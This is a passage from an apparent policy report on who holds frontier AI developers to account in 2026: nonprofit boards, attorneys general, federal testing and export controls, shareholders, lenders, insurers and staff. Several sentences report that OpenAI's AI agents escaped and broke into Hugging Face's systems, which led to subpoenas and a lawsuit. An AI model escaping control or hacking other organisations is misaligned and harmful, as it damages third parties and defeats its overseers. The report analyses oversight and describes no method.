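| 11 | The committee can halt releases | Its chair testified to two formal requests for a delay |
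| 13 | The company gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it needs | No sign of staff dedicated to overseeing the company |
| 14 | A second director sits only on the nonprofit's board | Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined on 9 September |
| 17 | The company publishes an annual report on the mission | None by early September, with the first due soon after |
| 18 | Leaders meet the attorney general's office regularly | Nothing about the number or content of the meetings |
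| 19 | The nonprofit gives notice of major changes | No known event that required notice |

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Kolter said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, that its questions had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. However, the committee already had the authority to halt releases before the memorandum, so some of these delays may have come before it. The public learned about the delays from the lawsuit, not from anything the memorandum required OpenAI to publish.

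Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". The safety committee consists of part-time directors. If it has no staff of its own, it must rely on the company's employees to tell it what needs attention.

That reliance became a serious concern in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation. As of September, the company had not disclosed whether the committee knew about the earlier warning signs.

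The attorneys general of Delaware and California both responded with powers they already had. Delaware served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for evidence (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). California issued a subpoena in September and sued the company on 16 November (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

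California is suing the company and the nonprofit for unfair competition and public nuisance, not for breach of the memorandum. The state wants court orders, the surrender of profits, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If the court counted each of the 80 incidents OpenAI reported as one violation, each defendant would owe only $200,000, so a court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more.

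Bonta has not publicly explained why the lawsuit relies on ordinary law, but the approach has clear advantages. The unfair competition law specifies a penalty, and the state does not have to prove what OpenAI's directors were thinking.

The state also seems to have received less than it needed under the memorandum's promise of "timely information". In its complaint, the state called much of OpenAI's response to its subpoenas a "smattering of publicly available information", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory had found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

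### Federal testing and the June order

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, is the federal government's main AI testing body. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

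NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply a version with reduced or no safeguards, which lets evaluators measure what a model could do if someone got around its protections. Experts from across the government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

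The agreements let officials learn early what a model can do, and they may help a developer find dangers it would have missed. The announcement mentions "voluntary product improvements" but no power to stop a release. CAISI's position is also less secure than an independent supervisor's would be. The Trump administration renamed it and changed its priorities, and according to Axios, a recent director, a former Anthropic employee, reportedly left under pressure after four days.

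Federal interest had grown after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with a new level of skill at hacking. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It gave the Treasury and two security agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and set a threshold, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The agencies then had to design a framework under which developers could voluntarily give the government early access to any model above the threshold for up to 30 days.

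In *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, Hayes, Jolson and colleagues (2026) point out that the order contains no penalty for a developer that declines and no power to delay or block a release. It also rules out turning the scheme into a mandatory licence. But they add that the government is a major customer, so a developer might find it hard to refuse. The wait for public release can exceed 30 days because the review comes before the developer shares the model with selected partners, who usually get access before the public.

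Industry may have influenced the order. Trump had planned to sign it on 21 May but postponed, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former chief AI adviser, and from industry leaders. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, describes the earlier draft as broader, but Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the two texts nearly identical. Hayes and colleagues identify one substantial concession, a cut in the proposed review period from 90 days to 30.

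In early August officials briefed a few invited companies on the finished framework and told them the government would not publish it. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported industry concern that other companies might not join because they did not know enough about the framework. In late September the leaders of several large companies signed a separate voluntary safety accord with Trump, as CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* mentions.

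### Pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI

While making these voluntary arrangements, the government was also in open conflict with Anthropic. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) gives a critical account of the conflict, tracing it to February 2026, when the company tried to negotiate the terms of a contract to supply AI for the military's classified systems.

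The Department of Defense tried to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that can exclude a company from defence work, and the dispute went to the federal courts. OpenAI signed a contract for classified work the day after the government acted against Anthropic. Any customer is entitled to choose another supplier, but the department could also damage Anthropic's business with other customers, which gave it far more power in the negotiation than an ordinary buyer would have.

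On 12 June, ten days after Trump's order, the Department of Commerce applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, another Anthropic model. Export controls normally restrict what a company may supply to foreign customers, but according to the Center for American Progress, these controls removed the public's access to both models.

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June, but only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had planned an open launch but limited it at the government's request. On 8 July the news outlet Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

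The bargaining ceiling introduced earlier helps explain why the export controls might have affected other companies. Suppose a 30-day review would cost a developer $100 million in delayed sales. If the developer expects no punishment for refusing, it will agree only if it gets something worth at least that much in return, such as a government contract. If it now sees a 10% chance that refusing would lead to export controls costing it $1.5 billion, its expected loss from refusing is $150 million, so agreeing to the review costs less. Using export controls once could therefore make the government's voluntary scheme more attractive to every developer.

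Heavy pressure could also make testing less useful. CAISI belongs to the same department that imposed the export controls, so a developer might worry about losing a product after an alarming test result. It might then give evaluators only the access it had promised and volunteer nothing else. Like the mine inspectors Ayres and Braithwaite described, evaluators who depend on candid staff have reason not to emphasize punishment. The June order provides for no warnings or fines, which leaves few milder sanctions to use.

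### The argument about licensing

The Center for American Progress argues that these steps amount to a licensing system without rules. The government decides which models need review, what standard they must meet, who can use them early and when the public can. Congress has passed no law giving it this role, and the companies subject to the framework have no published text of it. The center acknowledges that no single step creates a licence. Its argument depends on their combined effect, and above all on the treatment of Anthropic, which it sees as an implicit threat to everyone else.

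The center leans Democratic, but people with different politics share its concern. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the government was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that could be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under President Biden.

The center's evidence about motives is the weakest part of its argument. OpenAI limited its launch two weeks after the export controls, but it did not say it acted out of fear. It might have agreed anyway, because it wanted government work or shared the government's worries about hacking. The center also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But a company can change its behaviour without an explicit threat, and after 12 June any developer could see that refusing was risky.

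The administration defends its approach first on the grounds of speed and light regulation. In his June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), Trump attributes America's lead in AI partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". The Department of Commerce says it drafted the May agreements with the flexibility to respond quickly as AI advances.

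The government moved quickly. The August framework came about four months after Mythos was announced, whereas the EU's code took almost a year to draft. A detailed statute written in early 2026 might also have set the wrong threshold. Case-by-case agreements let CAISI change its tests whenever a new model makes the old ones too easy.

The government has good reasons to keep a hacking test secret, since publishing it would help developers train their models to pass it and might show attackers which weaknesses worry the government most. These reasons don't apply to the procedure, so the government could keep the questions classified and still publish who makes the decision, how long it may take, and how a developer can challenge it. The EU has published rules of this kind, including rules on what access officials can demand during a secret test. The White House did not answer Semafor's request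 to explain why it kept the framework private.

The secrecy also weakens the claim that the scheme places a light burden on business. A small developer that has not seen the framework cannot estimate how much a review will delay its product, and investors cannot either. Hayes and colleagues advise companies that build on frontier models not to promise customers a new model on the day of its release.

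### Whether the government is accountable

A government that bargains with developers makes decisions that affect other people, so Bovens's definition of accountability applies to it too. The attorneys general do fairly well by this standard. They are elected, Bonta published the memorandum, and newspapers and campaigners have examined it closely. In May 2026, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked Bonta to reconsider the deal in light of evidence from Musk's lawsuit. Its *CA Attorney General Must Revisit His Deal with OpenAI* (2026) calls for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and a review of whether the nonprofit's board was independent enough. However, the memorandum applies only to its two parties. A group that believes OpenAI has broken it can write to the attorney general, but the memorandum gives the group no right to sue OpenAI or even to receive a reply.

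Elections also only indirectly protect the people these officials represent. Jennings acts for all of humanity in this matter but answers to the voters of Delaware. Bonta's memorandum includes a promise to keep OpenAI's headquarters in California and mentions the company's jobs and tax payments, all of which help Californians but have little to do with safe AI.

California's dependence on the industry has since grown. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this funding helped turn its budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, which suggests that his office remains independent of the industry.

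The federal government is harder to hold to account. A company ordered to stop selling a model can challenge the order in court, as the litigation over the Pentagon's decision shows. But if the government only asks and the company agrees, there may be no order for a judge to review. The company may also prefer not to complain, because it will need the government's goodwill for its next model. Competitors and users may never learn of the request, and even if they do, they would find it hard to prove a legal injury.

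This creates opportunities for favouritism. The Center for American Progress gives the example of an administration that secretly approves early access to a powerful model for its own party before an election and refuses it to the other party. It also imagines a president who holds back one company's model while approving that of a competitor his family has invested in. It has no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out under an unpublished framework.

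The government's own interests could also affect its judgement. It buys AI for the military and also decides which models may go on sale, so it might treat a developer better after that developer makes a generous offer on a contract. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI has proposed giving the administration 5% of the shares in several AI companies, including OpenAI. As a shareholder, the government would profit from quick releases, which would give it a financial reason to shorten reviews.

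Congress is the obvious forum for questions about federal bargaining. Several senators have asked the administration for information about the August framework. The Center for American Progress wants hearings and a law that would let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model. The restriction would be subject to public disclosure and court review, and Congress could vote to overrule it. A restriction could take effect immediately and be reviewed afterward, so the law would not have to slow the government down.

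The administration could fix part of the problem without waiting for Congress. Whenever it asked a developer to delay or limit a release, it could publish the request, the name of the official responsible and the date the restriction would end. The public could then see whether the administration treated competing companies alike, even if the details of the danger stayed secret.

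## Investors, lenders and insurers

Frontier developers need a lot of outside money, mainly for computing power, and the people who provide it can set conditions before they pay. An early investor may ask for a seat on the board or a veto over new shares. A lender can add covenants, which are promises about how the borrower will behave, and demand early repayment if the borrower breaks one. Shareholders in a listed company can vote and are entitled to regular disclosures. An insurer can charge a careless company more. Any of them can also refuse to deal with the company.

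In November 2023, investors helped reverse a decision by OpenAI's board, though their aim was not to make the company safer. The board had dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that it had lost confidence in him. Microsoft, venture capital firms and OpenAI's staff pressed for his return, and he was back five days later, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. The directors had no legal duty to increase shareholders' profits, and the investors could not outvote them, but OpenAI could not easily continue without its investors and staff.

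A single investor's refusal has much less effect when others are eager to buy. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, selling about 980 million shares at $83 each. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that this price was above the company's announced range and that the sale raised $81.3 billion. A pension fund that stayed away because of safety concerns would not have left Anthropic short of money. Selling shares after a listing has even less direct effect, because another investor, not the company, pays for them.

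The listing forced Anthropic to disclose more. According to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, the filing contains about 94 pages of risks, including a warning that the company's models may behave in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". Investors can sue over misleading statements, which gives a company reason to be honest about risks, but also to list every conceivable one in general terms. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger.

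### How a shareholder proposal works

In the United States, a rule of the markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), lets a small shareholder put a proposal to all the other shareholders. In the 2026 annual meeting season, a shareholder could qualify by holding at least $2,000 worth of shares for at least three years. The shareholder sends the company a short text, usually asking for a report or a change of policy. The two sides may then negotiate, and the shareholder can withdraw the proposal in return for a concession.

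If they do not agree, the company must print the proposal in its annual meeting documents unless an exception applies, such as the one for proposals about ordinary business. The board normally adds its reasons for opposing the proposal. Most proposals are advisory, so the board can ignore even a majority vote. If a proposal wins less than 5% of the vote the first time, the company can refuse to print a similar one for several years, and the threshold rises for later attempts.

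Companies that wanted to exclude a shareholder proposal used to ask the SEC's staff whether they would object. The staff largely withdrew from this role for the 2026 season. According to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals in 2025. The staff agreed with Amazon on five, shareholders withdrew three, and four went to a vote. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none went to a vote.

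The staff's review had given shareholders a cheap way to contest an exclusion. Without it, they may have to sue, which few small investors can afford, so companies have less reason to offer concessions. Not every company took advantage of the change. Alphabet, Google's parent company, tried to exclude one proposal in both 2025 and 2026, and Meta tried to exclude two in 2025 and none in 2026. But shareholders submitted fewer proposals across the market, about 789 compared with 951 the year before, according to Mayer Brown's *The 2026 Proxy Season Shareholder Proposal Trends* (2026).

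### Votes on AI

The table shows support for AI-related proposals at three large companies. The Alphabet figures come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), which counts abstentions. The other figures come from Glass Lewis. A dash marks a proposal with no comparable figure for 2025.

| Company | Request | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Report on how data centres and AI affect its climate targets | 20.1% | 18.4% |
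| Amazon | Set up an AI advisory council focused on workers | – | 0.001% |
| Alphabet | Report on oversight of the data used to train AI | 12.3% | 12.2% |
| Alphabet | Report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation | – | 9.3% |
| Alphabet | Report on climate goals, given data centres' use of power | 8.2% | 7.3% |
| Alphabet | Make the board's audit committee responsible for overseeing AI | – | 3.7% |
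| Alphabet | Report on water use and AI development | – | 1.5% |
| Meta | Report on the risks of using outside data to train AI | 9.9% | 10.2% |
| Meta | Report on data centres and climate targets | – | 6.9% |

Average support for AI proposals at the three companies fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. Support for environmental and social proposals at all US companies was also low, averaging 10% in 2026, according to Alliance Advisors' *2026 U.S. Post Season Report* (2026). Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) puts the average for corporate governance proposals at 34%.

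The founders of Alphabet and Meta hold a majority of the votes at their companies through special shares that carry ten votes each. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates how the other shareholders voted by assuming that all the special shares went against every shareholder proposal. On that assumption, support for the report on training data rises from 12.2% to 37.6%, and support for the report on misinformation rises from 9.3% to 28.6%. These estimates are upper limits, because outside support was lower if some holders of special shares abstained or voted in favour.

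A proposal to give every Alphabet share one vote won 31.1% of the vote, or an estimated 95.9% excluding the special shares. The founders' votes therefore explain why Alphabet keeps its share structure. The AI proposals would have failed even without those votes, because most outside shareholders did not support them. Glass Lewis suggests that investors hesitate to overrule a board unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and a sensible solution.

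The closest Alphabet came to a concession was creating a risk and compliance committee in October 2025. The board later cited that committee as a reason to reject the proposal on the audit committee. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* treats this as the only case in which a proposal may have influenced the company. The evidence is thin, since the board could have wanted a risk and compliance committee anyway, and the new committee met only once in 2025.

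Some campaigners care less about the percentages. One supporter of the 2026 proposals on AI's energy use told Insurance Journal (2026) that the proposals let investors signal concern and educate others about the risks. However, the same article quotes a Canadian group that tried to use investor pressure to enforce companies' climate promises and found that it worked "only at the margins".

### Anthropic's trust and share structure

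Anthropic's listing documents, which it made public on 26 October 2026, leave outside investors even less power than Alphabet's do. Lichtenberg (2026) describes the company's five classes of shares in detail in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Holder | Power |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total on general matters |
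| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the vote on almost everything the trust does not decide |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | No vote unless the law requires one |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few specific matters |

Suppose that a shareholder proposes an independent review of every new model. The founders oppose it, but 60% of the Class A votes are in favour. Since Class A carries 49.9% of the total, the result is

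0.60 × 49.9% ≈ 30%

The founders also own Class A shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that these give each of them another 1.6% of all votes, or about 11% for the seven together. If they also cast those votes against the proposal, other shareholders have 38.7% of the total. If 60% of those remaining votes favor the proposal, it gets about 23% of all votes, and it would fail even if the other shareholders supported it unanimously.

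Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven founders can decide how to use the Class F share. If no four agree, its votes divide in the same proportions as the public's. A proposal with 60% of the Class A vote would then pass, so a serious disagreement among the founders could make outside shareholders important.

The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. It has five seats for trustees, who cannot have a financial stake in the company. It cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, but it can replace directors who refuse to do so. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), investors with preferred shares elected one director before the listing. Now the founders' votes decide who fills the three seats the trust does not control.

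It is less clear who can hold the trust to account. The trustees elect their own successors, and loops complained in early October that Anthropic had not published the agreement that governs the trust. thezvi reads the listing documents as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If so, the trust is a weaker check on the founders than its board majority suggests, particularly when staff agree with them.

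The trustees' expertise also matters, because they choose the people who will judge safety decisions. In October 2026 the four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. thezvi concluded that the trust looked like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. That may be too harsh, since experienced outsiders can hire experts and ask difficult questions, but a trustee needs some technical knowledge to recognise a poor answer.

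If fewer than three founders remain in their company for 90 days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the Class F share disappears, along with the founders' special vote. The trust's power has no end date. Anthropic's board would then divide into three groups that serve three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so shareholders still could not replace all the directors they elect at once.

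### Who bears the cost of a disaster

Shareholders receive the profits from a fast release but bear only part of the losses if it goes badly wrong, because they cannot lose more than they paid for their shares. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion would gain $15 billion by releasing a model now instead of testing it longer. The early release would add a 1% chance of a disaster that would destroy the company and do $5 trillion of damage to everyone else.

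The shareholders' expected loss is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, so on average they are $5 billion better off with the early release. Directors who served only their shareholders would therefore release the model, even though everyone else has an expected loss of $50 billion.

A widely diversified fund has a different interest. Suppose a pension fund owns 5% of the developer and 5% of every other listed company, and $2 trillion of the damage would fall on those other companies. Its share of the gain is $750 million. Its expected loss is 5% of 1% of $3 trillion, or $1.5 billion, so it should prefer the longer tests. Large index funds own part of almost the whole market, which in theory gives them more reason to care about safety than any other shareholders.

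This argument depends on what else the fund owns. It also has shares in chip makers, data centre companies and businesses that hope to save money with AI. If the early release also added $20 billion to the value of these companies, the fund's share of the total gain would rise to $1.75 billion, and it would favour the early release. The fund also has no financial reason to count the remaining $3 trillion of damage, which falls on people and organisations outside its portfolio.

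Votes at Alphabet give the theory little support so far. Many of Alphabet's outside shareholders are diversified funds, yet no AI proposal came close to a majority among outside shareholders. But most of those proposals concerned data, misinformation or the environment, so they are a poor test of how the funds would vote on a risk of catastrophe. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that providers of capital could price risk but more often reward speed.

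### Does weak shareholder control protect safety?

Anthropic's founders present their control as a way to protect its mission. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that the company warned investors it may make decisions that conflict with their financial interests, even in the long term. If the founders delayed a dangerous model and the share price fell by a third, shareholders could not vote them out. Shareholders with full control might have made the company less cautious, given the incentives above and how few shareholders at other companies supported the AI proposals.

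The opposing view is that the same protection also covers bad decisions. *The Case Against Multi-Class Share Structures for AI*, by Open MIC, a group that campaigns among investors, criticises structures that leave founders answerable to themselves. Meta, for example, spent years resisting shareholders who raised concerns about children's safety, and its founder had enough votes to defeat them every time. In August 2026 the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns.

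Founders can also have strong financial reasons to hurry. Each Anthropic founder's roughly 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion at the offer price. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which should weaken that motive, and the Class F share lets them keep their votes when they do. But they will then control a company in which they own little, so its decisions will depend more on their judgement than on their wealth.

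Fortune (2026) describes *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School about companies that appoint guardians of a mission who can override investors. Only three for-profit businesses have appointed such guardians. One attempt failed badly, OpenAI's nearly collapsed in 2023, and the third is Anthropic's.

Whether weak shareholder control makes Anthropic safer therefore depends mainly on the founders and the trust. Weak control removes one source of pressure for speed, but also a check that shareholders have seldom used for safety and might use after a scandal. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Under Delaware law, shareholders with enough stock can still sue if directors fail to do this, but the public cannot.

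### Lenders and suppliers

Even if shareholders cannot outvote a developer's founders, the company must still meet its financial commitments. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and The Tech Portal reports that $69.8 billion of this is due within a year. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that rate. The company also had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could survive a delayed product, but a long pause would be expensive.

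Lenders are in some ways better placed than shareholders to demand caution. They receive the same interest whether a new model is a modest success or a huge one, but can lose their money if the company collapses. A bank lending $5 billion could require an outside evaluation before each release and add half a percentage point to the interest rate if the developer skipped it. The increase would cost $25 million a year, which would not deter a developer that expected to gain $300 million by releasing early.

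Demanding the whole loan back would be a much stronger threat, but the developer may not believe it, because the bank might bankrupt its own borrower. A series of rising charges would be more credible, as in the enforcement pyramid. Lenders who hold convertible notes, which they can exchange for shares, are less cautious than other lenders because they profit from rapid growth. Anthropic has raised money through convertible notes.

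### Insurers

An insurer has to pay when something goes wrong, so it has a direct reason to inspect the companies it covers. An AI insurer could link its premiums to safety, as the nuclear industry's mutual insurer did. For example, it might charge a developer $20 million a year, or $12 million if the developer passed an independent audit. The developer would save money by accepting the audit if the audit and any repairs cost less than $8 million.

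Some insurers have preferred to avoid the risk. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let them exclude claims arising from generative AI in general liability policies. A business whose policy includes such a clause has to bear the loss itself if its chatbot defames someone. It may then press the developer to accept more of the liability, but its insurer no longer has a reason to check how either company behaves.

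Other insurers sell cover that depends on safety practice. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched publicly in 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own standard, which addresses problems such as data leaks and harmful outputs. An insurer that also sets the standard can lose money if its audits are careless, unlike an evaluator who earns the same fee whatever happens later. But it could also lose customers to a rival with an easier test.

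Insurance is least useful against the largest risks. Anthropic warned in its listing documents that a catastrophic AI incident could cause so much damage that the company could not get cover for it, according to International Business Times Australia. Every policy also has a limit, so an insurer that covers the first $1 billion of losses pays the same after a $1 billion accident as after a $1 trillion one. It therefore has good reason to make a developer prevent frequent, moderate failures, but little reason to pay for extra precautions that would only make a rare disaster less severe.

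## Workers at AI companies

A developer cannot do without the people who build its models as easily as Anthropic could raise $81 billion without any particular pension fund. Few people have trained a frontier model, and competitors are eager to hire them. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reports that Google DeepMind worries so much about losing staff that it has had no layoffs in years. Replacements are hard to train because the technology may change before they have learned it.

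Staff also know things that outsiders do not, such as which tests a model failed and who objected to its release. But one researcher alone has little bargaining power. If a resignation costs a company $3 million in recruitment and lost work, that is not enough to change a decision worth $500 million. If 300 researchers left in the same month and delayed the next model by half a year, the company might lose $2 billion. But each of them would have to give up a salary and perhaps millions of dollars in shares, and would achieve nothing if the others stayed. Confidentiality agreements also make it harder for researchers who leave to explain why in public.

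Automation may further weaken workers' position. DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that they want to organise before companies can claim that AI could replace them. Automation might strengthen their position for a while, because a company would struggle without the few people who supervise large numbers of AI agents. Once agents can do most of the supervision too, a walkout will disrupt the company much less.

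### The threat to leave

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff reversed Altman's dismissal by threatening to leave. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter saying they might move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. The board reinstated Altman, and only one of the four directors who had removed him stayed.

The threat was believable because carrying it out would have done the staff little harm. Microsoft had offered them all jobs, so they could have continued similar work under Altman, while the board would have had almost nobody left to run the company. Staff also had money at stake. They were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt.

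The revolt shows how much power AI researchers can have, but they used it against the body responsible for OpenAI's mission. They may have had good reason, since the board barely explained its decision, and a law firm that later reviewed the dismissal found that concerns about product safety did not cause it. Even so, future directors may hesitate to challenge a popular chief executive over a dangerous model, because they now know that the staff can defeat them.

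### Open letters

Signing a letter is safer than resigning but puts less pressure on the company. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, even though refusing put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

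That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop using such agreements to suppress criticism about risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with directors, regulators and independent experts. Ordinary whistleblower laws gave them little help because they cover reports of illegal conduct, and many of the risks the employees feared came from legal conduct.

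The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection soon quoted the letter at the start of an analysis of SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI. The legislature was already considering the bill when the letter appeared, so the letter can at most have strengthened the case for it. The governor vetoed SB 1047, but SB 53 gave some AI employees legal protection the following year.

Many more people signed "Pacing the Frontier", which appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from companies building frontier models. Willison (2026) gives a later figure of 1,324. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories wanted the US government to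 help build tools that could slow AI development if necessary.

The letter did not threaten employers. thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Amodei signed it and OpenAI publicly supported its aim. Their support probably made the letter more persuasive in Washington, but because management agreed with the request, the letter is a poor test of whether workers can hold a company to account.

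Letters opposing military work are a better test, and they mostly failed. In early 2026 nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. In April about 600 Google employees signed a petition against classified military work. Both companies made agreements with the Pentagon anyway.

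Google's staff had been more successful in 2018, when thousands signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google responded by pledging not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed the pledge in February 2025, as Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise* recounts. Employees had no contract that let them enforce the pledge.

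Google has also punished protest. The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026) reports that in 2024 the company dismissed 28 employees who had protested against Project Nimbus, a cloud and AI contract with the Israeli government. A large company can replace 28 people much more easily than 700.

### Resignations

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

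Within days, Amodei called for slower AI development and other company leaders agreed. They did so after Coxon's resignation (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*), but that does not show that he caused it. Amodei had already signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July, and Altman had said after the agents' escape that companies might have to pace development (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). Coxon may have influenced the timing of the leaders' statements, but the only clear result of his resignation was that a senior colleague publicly admitted the problem.

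Coxon acknowledged that his departure would not by itself slow the race, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. A company can hire someone less worried to do the same job. If its most cautious researchers keep leaving, fewer people inside will object to risky decisions, and those who left will no longer know what the company is doing.

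The effect of resignations at Google DeepMind is easier to trace. Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations* describes how Alex Turner, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori left in 2026 over Google's military work. Kirsch and Liguori also drew attention to a contract clause that barred researchers from criticising the company for life.

Kirsch said he had raised the clause in a formal disclosure in September and that nothing had changed. On 21 October he published it, and Liguori spoke to the BBC. Nine days later an executive told staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who left, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Google also stopped applying the ban to new employees after they leave. It did not immediately amend existing contracts, but Steinhorn reported in December that it was looking to.

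The clause was probably unenforceable in the most serious cases, because British law voids any term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. But employees who are unsure of their rights may still keep quiet. Google had little to lose by giving up the clause, and keeping it would have put off people it wanted to hire. Google would have lost revenue and the government's goodwill by leaving a Pentagon contract, and the resignations did not persuade it to leave.

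### The union campaign at Google DeepMind

A union could give DeepMind's staff a lasting right to negotiate. The campaign in London began after Google removed its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. In May 2026, 98% of the votes cast by DeepMind members of the Communication Workers Union favoured seeking recognition. Google told Fortune (2026) that there had been no vote to unionise, and the ballot had been open only to union members.

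Google refused to recognise the union voluntarily but agreed to talks through a state-backed conciliation service, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). The talks produced no agreement. On 12 November the Communication Workers Union and another union, Unite, applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, which settles recognition disputes in Britain. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports that they asked the committee to confirm they had enough support for a ballot, whose result would bind Google.

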